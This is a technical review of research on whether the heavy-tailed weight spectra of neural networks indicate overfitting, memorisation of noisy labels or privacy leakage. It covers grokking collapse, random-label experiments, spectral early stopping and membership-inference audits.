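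However, they did not match any of these patterns to a training image. A shape like an 8 could be a copy of one training example, but it could also be an average of all 100 eights, or a general template that would fit unseen eights equally well. Only a copy would be memorisation in the sense of storing information about a particular example. A simple check would be to find the closest image to each pattern among the 1,000 training images, and among 1,000 images the network never saw. If the patterns are memorised examples, the training matches should be clearly closer.

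The follow-up is more cautious, calling the pictures descriptive, and adds some behavioural evidence. Prakash and Martin tested the collapsed network on images with shuffled pixels, and its answers were concentrated on a few digits. It almost always classified random noise as a 5. When they replaced a trap direction in the first layer with a random one, the bias towards 5 on real test images became much weaker, so the direction does affect the network's mistakes. But classifying noise as a 5 shows that the network has a strong default answer, not that it has stored a particular 5. The reported bias also doesn't obviously fit with a leading vector that looks like an 8.

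They then tested whether removing traps helps. Starting from a collapsed network with 50.33% test accuracy, they trained it for another 3,000 passes through the data:

- Ordinary training left test accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.75%.
- Editing the largest weights, with a matched number and total size of changes, raised it to 58.92%.
- Removing the traps during training raised it to 64.46%.

This is good evidence that the traps contributed to the loss of accuracy, though most of the loss probably had other causes or could not be undone so quickly. The evidence about memorisation is weaker. If the traps stored training images, removing them should make the network worse at classifying those images. Instead, training accuracy rose from 99.2% to 100%. But training continued throughout, so the network could have relearned whatever the removal erased, and the result doesn't rule out stored images.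 When Prakash and Martin removed traps one at a time without further training, some removals improved test accuracy, some reduced it and some had almost no effect.

### How one large weight creates a trap

An appendix to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* proves that one sufficiently large weight is enough to produce a correlation trap. The proof uses the fact that a weight of size w gives X an eigenvalue of at least w²/N, before or after shuffling. This is because the largest eigenvalue of X is at least vᵀXv for any vector v of length 1. If v has a 1 in the position of the column that contains w and zeros elsewhere, then vᵀXv is the sum of the squared weights in that column divided by N, which is at least w²/N.

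If w²/N exceeds the upper edge of the random baseline, the shuffled matrix must have an eigenvalue beyond that edge. For a layer with N and M units on its two sides, and ordinary weights with standard deviation σ, the condition simplifies to

|w| > σ(√N + √M)

The first layer of the digit network has N = 784 and M = 200, so w must be more than 42.1 times σ to create a trap. The usual starting weights for this layer are uniform random numbers between −1/28 and 1/28. Multiplying them by 8 gives a range of about ±0.286 and a standard deviation of 0.165. If the standard deviation of the ordinary weights stayed near 0.165, any weight larger than about 6.95 would create a trap.

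The paper reports a weight of −14.78 in this layer after the collapse, about 50 times the largest possible starting weight in magnitude. This weight implies an eigenvalue of at least 14.78²/784 = 0.279, while the baseline ends at 0.062. The trap would remain even if σ had doubled during training, because the condition holds for any σ below 0.35.

The second layer has 200 units on each side and an initial σ of 0.327, so the threshold is 9.2. The largest weight the paper reports there is −4.68, about half the threshold in magnitude, yet the layer has a trap. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a weight below the threshold can still produce an outlier.

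The appendix overstates how large a weight needs to be to produce an outlier. It describes its threshold as the exact point where an outlier appears in a standard model of random noise plus one strong direction. In that model, outliers appear at smaller weights, once |w| exceeds σ(NM)^(1/4), which is about 3.3 in the first layer and 4.6 in the second. The weight of −4.68 is just above the second threshold in magnitude, provided that σ has not grown. The second-largest weight reported for the first layer, +5.67, could produce a trap of its own.

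A trap that comes from one huge weight is weak evidence of memorisation unless we know what the weight does. It would help to know which pixel feeds the weight of −14.78, because many pixels near the border of an MNIST image are dark in nearly all training images. A huge weight on one of these would hardly affect training accuracy but could cause a wrong prediction on a test image where that pixel is bright. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a network can lose accuracy on new images without storing a recognisable digit.

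### A transformer that adds numbers

The second network learns addition modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it must return the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with one layer and eight weight matrices. It trains on some of the possible pairs and is tested on the others.

The exponents change very differently here. The table gives α for each matrix, along with the number of traps after the collapse. There were no traps before the collapse.

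| Weight matrix | α before grokking | α around peak accuracy | α in the collapse | Traps in the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.81 | 1.92 | 3.57 | 7 |
| Attention queries | 4.04 | 2.86 | 3.17 | 3 |
| Attention keys | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 5 |
| Attention values | 4.66 | 1.56 | 3.87 | 3 |
| Attention output | 3.85 | 1.57 | 4.04 | 4 |
| First feed-forward | 4.99 | 1.71 | 4.74 | 5 |
| Second feed-forward | 5.22 | 2.17 | 5.03 | 7 |
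| Unembedding | 3.27 | 2.37 | 3.53 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 | 4.88 |
| **Average test accuracy** | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.68 | |

A warning threshold of α < 2 would have flagged four of the eight matrices when the network was 97% accurate on new sums, and none after the collapse. The paper's text mentions selected layers with α below 2 in the collapse, but the lowest value for the collapse in its table is 3.17. Traps are a much better warning sign, since every matrix has several in the collapse and none earlier.

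*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* attributes the exponents here to unreliable fits. Before grokking, at peak accuracy and after the collapse, the power law in most layers extends over the entire spectrum, not just the tail, with an overall exponent far below 2. The paper concludes that nearly all the layers are strongly overfitted in every phase, and describes the state at peak accuracy as rule-based memorisation. It explains the later rise in α by traps that disturb the fit, and interprets the collapse as catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses something it had already learned.

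The warning about the fits is reasonable, but the conclusion about overfitting is not. A network that gets 97% of unseen sums right has not overfitted in the usual sense. If a very heavy tail counts as overfitting even when test accuracy is nearly perfect, high test accuracy cannot count as evidence against the theory. "Rule-based memorisation" is also a confusing name, because people normally contrast memorisation with learning a rule that works for unseen cases.

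### Why a general rule could produce a very heavy tail

The addition network's spectrum has a simpler explanation. A network can do modular addition with waves. It represents each number x by the cosine and sine of 2πkx/113 for a few frequencies k, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Waves repeat, so the remainder after division by 113 comes out automatically. Three frequencies need only six directions, a cosine and a sine for each. This compact rule works for all pairs of numbers, and it requires a few directions to be much stronger than the rest.

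The paper's own measurements fit this picture. It decomposes the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a list of 128 values, into waves of different frequencies. The same three frequencies are strongest in every phase. From the figures in the paper, their share of the matrix's total squared weight rises from 28% before grokking to 89% at the peak, then falls to 12% in the collapse. An even spread over all frequencies would give them 5%.

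The six largest eigenvalues of a matrix always hold at least as much of the total as any six perpendicular directions. If we ignore the one row for the equals sign, the top six therefore hold at least 89% of the total at peak accuracy, and the other 107 or so share at most 11%. On average, each of the top six is at least 150 times as large as each of the others. Very heavy-tailed layers have this kind of imbalance, but here it comes from a rule that generalises.

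The explanation also accounts for the rise in α from 1.92 to 3.57. In the collapse, the embedding no longer concentrates on the three frequencies, so its largest eigenvalues stand out less and the fitted exponent increases. The explanation does not show why the smaller eigenvalues also follow a power law, as the paper observes.

Other work on grokking suggests that the concentration of a spectrum is a poor guide to whether a network generalises. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures effective rank, which, like stable rank, estimates how many directions a layer uses. Networks trained at three different levels of weight decay all grokked, but the final effective rank of their first layer ranged from about 71 to 116, out of a possible 128. Much stronger weight decay reduced the layer to a single direction, and test accuracy never rose above chance. *Spectral Entropy Collapse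 as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also finds that the spectra of fully connected networks can become concentrated without grokking.

### Early warnings, chance accuracy and trap counts

The papers overstate some of these results. The 2025 version says that α < 2 "invariably heralded" the collapse, and both versions call α an early warning. But in the digit network, no layer's average exponent was below 2 at the accuracy peak. The 2026 version says that α drops below 2 just after the significant fall in test accuracy, when the collapse has already begun. The evidence that traps appear early is somewhat better, since one figure shows a trap in the second layer "right before collapse".

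A proper test of early warning would take measurements at a fixed early point in many runs and check whether they predict which runs collapse later. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) does this with features such as weight decay, weight norm and test accuracy at epoch 1,000. It fits a classifier to 998 runs and then applies it to 50 new ones. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, the classifier ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, below the 85% target the study had set in advance. Nobody has reported a comparable test for α or traps.

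Test accuracy fell severely in both networks but stayed well above chance, contrary to the 2026 abstract's claim that it "collapses back to chance". Guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on modular addition. The digit network fell to about 50%, while the addition network averaged 68% during the collapse and scored 60% at the checkpoint the paper examines in detail.

At peak accuracy, the average α was 2.02 in the addition network and 2.9 ± 0.2 in the digit network, so the further claim that it is close to 2 in both networks is true only of the addition network. The digit network's results therefore support the idea that exponents far below 2 are bad, but not that 2 is the best value.

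The trap counts at peak accuracy are also inconsistent. One table in Prakash and Martin's 2025 version lists one trap in each of the digit network's two layers at the peak without weight decay, but the text below it says that neither layer had any before the collapse, and another table gives zero for the first layer. The February 2026 version changes both counts of one to zero without comment. The May 2026 follow-up by Prakash and Martin repeats the zeros, but its robustness check on all three layers gives an average of 2.33 traps around the peak and 34 in the collapse.

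Including the third layer can't fully explain these larger numbers, because that layer has only ten eigenvalues and so can add at most ten traps to the 8.5 in the first two. The counts must come from different runs or settings. In all versions, traps become much more common in the collapse, but a healthy network may also have some.

In 2025, α was the main signal and traps were supporting evidence. By February 2026, traps were the main signal and α was secondary, and the May follow-up reports no tail exponents. This change was sensible given the addition network's results, but it means the case for α < 2 depends mainly on the digit network.

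### Replications and earlier cases of late collapse

Most of the replication so far comes from the same two researchers. The follow-up shows the collapse in ten runs of the digit network and two of the addition network. It also adds a third network, a small GPT-2-style language model that learns to combine two facts into a third. After 1.5 million steps, this model had also lost a substantial part of its test accuracy, and traps appeared around the time its test error started to rise.

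Independent work supports late collapses in accuracy but not the spectral explanation for them. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* also finds that some transformers lose their accuracy after grokking while others keep it, and that weight decay is the most important feature for predicting which will do so. However, its features don't include tail exponents or trap counts. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* discusses anti-grokking, but its runs end at 50,000 steps, long before the digit network's accuracy peaked.

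The 2026 version calls anti-grokking "previously unreported", which is only partly right. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) had already described "misgrokking", in which a network reaches perfect training and test accuracy and then suddenly gets much worse on test data. Its examples use very simple networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. Training first reaches one kind of solution, and weight decay later moves the network to another. If the early solution suits the task and the late one does not, test accuracy drops.

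In Lyu and colleagues' theory, stronger weight decay makes the sudden switch come earlier. Without weight decay, their modular-addition network still eventually reached perfect test accuracy, but the change was no longer sharp. Weight decay seems to have the opposite effect in the digit network, which collapsed without it and largely kept its accuracy with it. Still, Lyu and colleagues' work shows that a late collapse can occur for reasons unrelated to traps.

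### Whether the optimiser caused the collapse

AdamW may have caused the large weights. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. A weight can therefore keep moving at nearly full speed even when its gradients are tiny, whereas plain gradient descent would barely move it. At the digit network's learning rate of 0.0005, a weight moving consistently in one direction needs about 30,000 of the ten million available steps to reach −14.78.

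Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found a related instability very late in training with Adam and AdamW. The last layer's weights grow quickly, the training error spikes, and the weights level off before the cycle repeats. They saw these slingshots in many kinds of networks, but never with plain gradient descent. For a simple quadratic error function, they show that convergence is guaranteed if the curvature is below 2ε/μ, where μ is the learning rate. With the digit network's settings, that limit is 0.00004, so the guarantee covers only very flat regions. Larger values of ε made the slingshots disappear.

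*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces such spikes to Adam's running estimate of gradient size. When gradients start to grow after a period when they were small, the estimate can keep falling for a while, which makes the steps too large.

Slingshots don't fully explain anti-grokking, however. In Thilak and colleagues' experiments, they tended to come with better test accuracy, and grokking without weight decay almost always began at a slingshot. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) speculates that slingshots push networks towards simpler solutions. To cause anti-grokking, the same instability would have to help at one stage and do harm much later, and nobody has shown that it does, though it is possible.

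Rounding errors are another candidate, at least for the addition network. Classifiers usually turn their output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed that without regularisation, the scores in grokking tasks can grow until the computer can no longer represent the softmax result accurately. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this can happen once the correct answer's score leads the others by about 17. The remaining error then rounds to zero, and the example stops contributing to training. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

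Softmax collapse can't explain the digit network, which used squared error without softmax and the more precise 64-bit number format. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), which also trains MNIST networks for a very long time, treats the problem as specific to losses that use softmax. For the addition network, the papers' hyperparameter tables list the architecture but not the loss function, optimiser or number format. Its scores did grow, and their strongest wave component was about seven times as large during the accuracy collapse as at peak accuracy. But Prieto and colleagues found that softmax collapse prevents networks from grokking, which is different from losing accuracy after grokking.

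The weight-decay run can't separate these explanations from overfitting, because weight decay would limit the growth of the weights whatever caused it. Repeating the digit experiment with plain gradient descent or a much larger ε would be more informative. If the network still lost test accuracy and its exponents still fell below 2, the optimiser probably wouldn't be the cause. If both effects disappeared, α < 2 in this network would more likely be a sign of unstable optimisation than of overfitting.

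## Networks trained on noisy or random labels

In the digit and addition networks, nobody could say for certain which training examples the weights had stored. Randomly chosen labels remove this doubt, because no general rule about pictures would predict the label "ship" for a picture of a cat. A network that reproduces thousands of these labels must have stored information about individual pictures. Researchers can therefore examine its spectrum knowing that the network has memorised.

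Researchers usually train two copies of a network on the same images, one with true labels and one with random labels, until both fit their training data almost perfectly. In other runs, they replace only some of the labels with random ones. With ten classes, a tenth of the random replacements are correct, so 60% noise leaves 54% of the labels wrong. The test labels stay true, so a network that has learned only random labels scores about 10% on the test set.

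### Two mechanisms with opposite predictions

Suppose training adds a number of stored items to a layer, each with its own input direction vᵢ, output direction uᵢ and strength sᵢ. If the directions are perpendicular and we ignore the random starting weights, then

W = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

and the eigenvalues of X are sᵢ²/N. The effect of memorisation on α depends on how unequal the strengths are.

Random labels share no pattern, so a network may need a separate direction for each of many examples, all of similar strength. The largest eigenvalues are then close together, which makes the logarithms in the formula for α small and α high. If the network instead relies on a few stored prototypes for many inputs, a few directions become much stronger than the rest and α is low. HT-SR's warning about exponents below 2 fits this prototype mechanism, whereas storing many unrelated labels should raise α.

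### Tail exponents under true and random labels

In the most direct comparison, Loftus (2026, *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*) trained two copies of a small fully connected network on MNIST digits. Both exceeded 99% training accuracy. The table describes their first layer, which has 512 eigenvalues.

| | Untrained | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |
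| Exponent as reported | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Equivalent α | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Eigenvalues above the random baseline | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the baseline | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Effective rank, as a share of the maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The reported exponents appear to be on the cumulative scale, where values are 1 lower than α. Loftus applies the Hill estimator to the top 10% of eigenvalues and reports 6.5 for an untrained layer. For a layer of this shape, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives 6.5 on the cumulative scale and an α of 7.5. The 2.1 reported for true labels would therefore correspond to an α of about 3.1, which is not close to HT-SR's boundary.

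Memorising random labels made the tail lighter. The difference was larger in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, than in the digit networks. The convolutional network's main dense layer had an equivalent α of 3.1 with true labels and 7.1 with random ones. The layer's very elongated shape inflates α, but both copies have the same shape, so the comparison is fair. Random labels also take longer to fit, so Loftus compared the digit networks at equal training loss, and the gap remained.

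Loftus counted 33 outlying eigenvalues with true labels and 389 with random ones, which supports the many-directions mechanism. Adding a matrix of rank r to a random matrix can push at most r eigenvalues past the upper edge of the baseline. Learning a rule for ten classes should need roughly ten directions, whereas fitting thousands of unrelated labels could use every direction in the layer.

These counts also help explain the exponents. The top 10% of the spectrum contains 51 eigenvalues. With random labels, all 51 are outliers. With true labels, 33 are outliers and 18 are ordinary, so the values differ widely and the exponent is low. The lower exponent for true labels may therefore partly reflect the gap between outliers and ordinary eigenvalues rather than a genuine power law.

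### Intermediate noise levels

Loftus also trained the digit network three times at each of 21 noise levels from 0% to 100%. The exponent of the second layer rose with the noise. When Loftus predicted test accuracy at each level from a line fitted to the other 20, the exponent accounted for 98.4% of the variance, effective rank for 75%, and the best measure based on the size of the weights for 15%.

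The relationship nearly disappeared when the labels were clean and the networks differed instead in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. Across 180 combinations of these settings, the exponent accounted for 17% of the variance in test accuracy, slightly less than the overall size of the weights did (22%). So although the exponent tracks label noise within one fixed design, it is a poor guide to which of several differently trained networks is better.

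Loftus turned the relationship into a noise detector and applied it to CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. The noise estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong and by 9 points when about 40% were wrong. But the detector first has to be calibrated on networks trained with known amounts of noise, which someone who has only a finished model's weights can't do.

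### Effective rank and alignment between layers

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (2024) had already found that random labels spread a layer's weights over more directions. The middle layers of a fully connected network had much higher effective rank when it was trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels than with true ones. In both cases, training used a constant learning rate and continued until the network made no training errors. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports similar results for VGG and for an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, although the LSTM never fitted its random labels completely.

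The same experiments measured alignment, or how closely the strongest output directions of one layer match the strongest input directions of the next. The middle layers became aligned and stayed so with true labels, but with random labels the alignment appeared early and then faded. Yunis suggests that networks may need alignment to pass signals from input to output. The early alignment could also mean that the network starts with a few shared directions and loses them when it has to store individual examples, though the experiments don't test this.

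Loftus's first layer seems to contradict these results, because its effective rank was lower with random labels than with true ones (0.47 against 0.61). The convolutional network's dense layer is consistent with Yunis, with an effective rank of 0.93 with random labels and 0.69 with true ones. The first layer may differ because effective rank depends on the whole spectrum, while the tail exponent depends only on its top. If three quarters of the eigenvalues grow and the rest do not, the spectrum becomes more uneven even though the largest eigenvalues are similar in size. The effective ranks in the two papers are also not directly comparable, because Loftus computes them from eigenvalues and Yunis from singular values.

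### Where a layer stores wrong labels

High effective rank shows that a layer uses many directions, but does not identify which ones hold the memorised labels. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) looked for these directions by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and tracking when accuracy fell. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled.

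When a miniature AlexNet was trained on true labels, Staats and colleagues could remove about 90% of the singular values from one convolutional layer before training accuracy dropped sharply. With fully shuffled labels, the limit was about 30%. They conclude that the largest singular values hold the general rule and that intermediate ones hold most of the label noise.

If so, deleting the intermediate singular values should erase the memorised wrong labels and leave the rule intact. In a fully connected network trained with 40% label noise, removing about 90% of the singular values raised test accuracy by up to 2.5 percentage points. Noise in the weights also slightly inflates the largest singular values. When Staats and colleagues corrected for this too, the gain reached 6 points in some networks.

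Most of the singular vectors that hold label noise look random, so a method that treats departure from the random baseline as the sign of learned information can miss it. In an extreme example from Thamm and colleagues, one network learns to copy another whose weights are random, and even a perfect copy matches the predictions for random matrices. A layer can therefore store a great deal of information without having an unusual spectrum.

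Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, tested the connection during training. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor. Their version subtracts roughly the same amount from each, so the smallest singular values shrink by the largest proportion. They trained networks on 3,000 MNIST images and fine-tuned the language model BERT on four text-classification tasks, with 10% to 60% of the labels replaced.

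At 60% label noise, spectral weight decay improved test accuracy over ordinary weight decay by up to 17.8 percentage points on MNIST and up to 4.6 points on the text tasks. The MNIST networks also memorised fewer of the corrupted labels. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Andriianov and colleagues changed how training treats weak directions and memorisation fell.

The treatment that reduced memorisation should, on its own, make tails heavier, which fits poorly with a simple reading of low α as a sign of memorisation. Subtracting the same amount from each singular value widens the relative spread of the eigenvalues, and a wider spread means a lower α. For example, singular values of 10 and 5 have eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 4. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 8 and 3, and the factor rises to 7.1. This effect is inferred from the update rule, not measured, and the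 rest of training also changes the weights.

Gradients can be used to follow this process during training. Each training example has a gradient, the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured the effective rank of these gradients in the last layer, which reflects how many directions they occupy. It peaked at 28.9 with clean labels and 97.1 with 60% label noise. Of the 100 examples that raised the rank most, 69% to 96% had corrupted labels, depending on the network and dataset.

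The rank fell again once the network had fitted the wrong labels. The weights could still store those labels, because fitting an example shrinks its gradient without necessarily removing the stored information. Bathula and Joshi's result supports the many-directions mechanism for learning wrong labels, but it doesn't include a tail exponent for the trained layer.

### Heavy tails in networks trained on difficult data

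One earlier result seems to point the other way. Meng and Yao (2022), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, found that heavy tails appear more often when a classification problem is hard. They generated artificial data with two, five or eight classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, and controlled the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = average distance between class centres / standard deviation within a class

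When this ratio is low, the clouds overlap and even the best possible rule makes many mistakes. A network that fits every training point must then memorise many of those points, much as it would with wrong labels, even though the labels are correct.

Meng and Yao found that as the ratio rose, the final spectra changed from heavy-tailed, through a transitional type, to light-tailed spectra that matched the random baseline. More classes made heavy tails more likely. The pattern extended to real images when LeNet, a miniature AlexNet and VGG11 were trained with small batches. All three had light tails on MNIST, where they reached 99% test accuracy, and heavy tails on the harder CIFAR-10, where they reached 64%, 76% and 81%.

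The conflict with Loftus is mostly about vocabulary. Meng and Yao call a spectrum heavy-tailed when its bulk clearly departs from the random baseline, even if the fitted exponent isn't low. Loftus's random-label layer was more than three times as far from the baseline as the true-label layer, but it had the higher exponent. Both studies find that memorisation disturbs the bulk of the spectrum, but neither finds that it pushes α below 2.

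Meng and Yao also argue that heavy tails reflect excessive extraction of information and lead to overfitting when the data is noisy, whereas they reflect healthy feature learning when the data is complex but informative. The spectra can look alike in both cases, so someone who has only the weights would need to know something about the data to tell whether heavy tails indicate overfitting.

### Stopping training when the spectrum changes

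Meng and Yao nevertheless built a stopping rule that needs no test data. After each saved epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they compare a histogram of a layer's eigenvalues with a fitted Marchenko–Pastur density and add up the absolute differences. For a layer with n eigenvalues, training should stop once this distance stays above

0.4 · √(log n) / n^(1/3)

for three consecutive checks. With 512 eigenvalues, the threshold is about 0.12, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. The 2021 preprint of *Impact of classification difficulty* compares accuracy at the stopping point with accuracy after 248 epochs. The table uses the first layer to trigger the rule. The artificial data have eight classes, so guessing gives 12.5%.

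| Data and network | Stopping epoch | Test accuracy when stopped | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, SNR about 1.1 | 7 | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| Artificial, SNR about 2.1 | 7 | 49.4% | 44.8% |
| Artificial, SNR about 4.2 | 8 | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Artificial, SNR about 6.4 | never | – | 99.1% |
| MNIST, LeNet, batch size 16 | 16 | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet, batch size 16 | 8 | 61.6% | 65.0% |
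| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet, batch size 64 | 5 | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small AlexNet, batch size 16 | 3 | 69.1% | 10.0% |

The rule works well on the noisiest artificial data, where further training does harm. Even on that data, it did not help a second, wider network and usually lowered its accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the first alarm often lowers accuracy by several points, because the spectrum changes while the network is still learning useful features. In the last row, training became unstable and accuracy fell to chance, so stopping early avoided a failure that was not ordinary overfitting.

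In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained three small English-to-Chinese translation models and followed one attention matrix in the first layer. They recommend stopping when a power law best fits the tail of its spectrum, after allowing for the length of the tail. They take a well-formed heavy tail as a sign that the model has finished learning, not that it has begun to overfit. A practical drawback is that nobody can be sure the fit has peaked until training has gone past that point.

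Only *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of crash-classification models, uses α < 2 as the signal. In a typical BERT run, α fell below 2 at epoch 5, two epochs before the loss on held-out data visibly worsened. But stopping training when either the α signal or the loss signal appeared produced an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) equal to or slightly lower than using the loss alone. In ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights across layers, the α signal came later than the loss signal, at epoch 11.2 on average against 8.0.

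### When memorisation might still produce a very heavy tail

The evidence from random labels strongly favours the many-directions mechanism. Exponents rise, there are more outliers, and deleting or suppressing weaker directions removes memorised labels. Memorisation goes with exponents of 4.5 and 7.1 here, well above 2, as in the digit network before it grokked.

Loftus's networks fit well with HT-SR's older claim that lower exponents accompany better generalisation, so these results don't refute HT-SR as a whole. They don't test what happens when α is below 2, because none of the reported exponents is that low after conversion to α.

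The prototype mechanism remains possible under other conditions. The digit network whose α fell below 2 was trained for an extremely long time on true labels, which, unlike random labels, allow images of the same class to share a template. Whether that network stored prototypes is still unproven.

Long training alone may not be enough. Staats and colleagues trained some noisy-label networks far past perfect training accuracy, and deleting singular values no longer improved them. Test accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions, which suggests that the rule had spread into weaker directions instead of concentrating in the strongest ones. However, they didn't measure α in these networks. A more decisive experiment would train the digit network on random labels for the same ten million steps. If its exponents still fell below 2, shared templates could not be the reason, and the optimiser would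 be the more likely cause.

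## Does the tail exponent predict leakage of training records?

When researchers train a network on random labels, they know what it has memorised because they assigned the labels themselves. Most networks train on correct labels, and the usual test of memorisation for them is membership inference. An auditor looks at how the network responds to a record and guesses whether that record was in the training set. If the guesses are better than chance, the network's behaviour depends on which records it saw, so it must have stored something about them. This test would reveal that the hospital network from the first section was trained on its one unusual patient, even if the network had perfect test accuracy.

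### How an auditor guesses membership

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a network, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the auditor a training record or a new record from the same source. The auditor can query the network and must guess which kind of record it was shown.

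The simplest strategy is to guess that a record was in the training set whenever the network's loss (its prediction error) on it is low, since training reduces the loss on training records. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the network was trained on them. Carlini and colleagues made this guess for the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss and were right only 48% of the time.

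Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), accounts for how difficult each record is. The auditor trains many reference networks in the same way as the target, some with the record and some without it. Each network assigns a probability p to the record's correct label, and the auditor converts this into a score, log(p/(1 − p)). The scores roughly follow one bell curve for networks trained with the record and another for networks trained without it. The auditor then checks which curve better fits the target's score.

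If the two curves are far apart, training on the record greatly changes how networks respond to it, which is what memorisation means here. To see which images were memorised, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set. The curves were much further apart for these than for ordinary training images.

### Two scores that can disagree

Researchers usually report two scores for an attack. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The low-false-positive score is the share of members the auditor identifies with a threshold so strict that only one non-member in 1,000 passes it, so guessing would score 0.001.

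The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network fully exposes 1% of its training records and reveals nothing about the rest. Its AUC is 0.505, and the auditor identifies about 1.1% of members at the strict threshold. A second network reveals a little about every record, which raises members' scores by half a standard deviation. Its AUC is higher, at 0.64, but the auditor identifies only about 0.5% of members at that threshold. Carlini and colleagues argue that the low-false-positive score matters more for privacy, because confidently identifying even a few people is a serious breach.

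Neither score simply measures overfitting. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Carlini and colleagues trained, some had the same gap between training and test accuracy but differed a hundredfold in the low-false-positive score. More accurate networks also tended to leak more. A measure based on the weights could therefore be useful if it detects differences in leakage that the accuracy gap doesn't reflect.

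### Forty-four networks on each of two datasets

Richard Preen and Jim Smith, of the University of the West of England, looked for such a measure in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. They wanted it for secure facilities that hold sensitive research data and must check trained models for leaks before releasing them. LiRA takes a lot of computation because every check requires many reference networks, whereas WeightWatcher needs only the trained model's weights.

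They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table of 58,310 records with 180 numerical features and ten classes. Each set covered 11 architectures (one to eight hidden layers of 512 to 4,096 units), each trained at two learning rates, with and without weight decay. Every network trained for 100 epochs on unaltered labels. They then attacked each network using LiRA with 64 reference networks, and compared the results with WeightWatcher's measures, combined over layers into one value per network.

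The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The log α-norm is a WeightWatcher measure that combines the tail exponent with the size of the eigenvalues.

| Measure | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | Low-false-positive score, CIFAR-10 | Low-false-positive score, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
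| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Preen and Smith also tested how well each measure identified high-risk networks, which they defined as those with a low-false-positive score above 0.015, or 15 times the score for guessing. Given one high-risk network and one other, α ranked them correctly about three times in four (0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Volkert). The results were similar with cut-offs of 10 and 20 times the score for guessing. Stable rank scored 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.29 on Volkert, where it usually picked the wrong network.

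The generalisation gap scored 0.47 and 0.79. The 0.79 is less impressive than it looks, because on Volkert the gap correlates negatively with the low-false-positive score. The flag probably worked by treating networks with smaller gaps as riskier, the opposite of what an auditor would normally assume.

### What the signs suggest

A smaller α means a heavier tail, so the negative correlations in the third and fourth columns mean that some records were identified more confidently in networks with heavier tails, as HT-SR would predict. But heavier tails did not go with more leakage overall. α and AUC were almost uncorrelated on CIFAR-10, and on Volkert the networks with lighter tails had higher AUC.

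One possible explanation for these results is that heavy-tailed networks store a few records very strongly while light-tailed ones store a little about many. That would resemble the prototype and many-directions mechanisms proposed for noisy labels. But on Volkert, stable rank, the generalisation gap and test accuracy, like α, all correlate positively with AUC and negatively with the low-false-positive score. A more general difference between the networks, such as their size or how far training had progressed, could explain all four patterns.

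The correlations are also imprecise. For a correlation of −0.36 across 44 networks, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to −0.1. That interval is probably too narrow, because the 44 networks are 11 architectures, each trained four ways. The agreement between the two datasets is more persuasive than either correlation alone.
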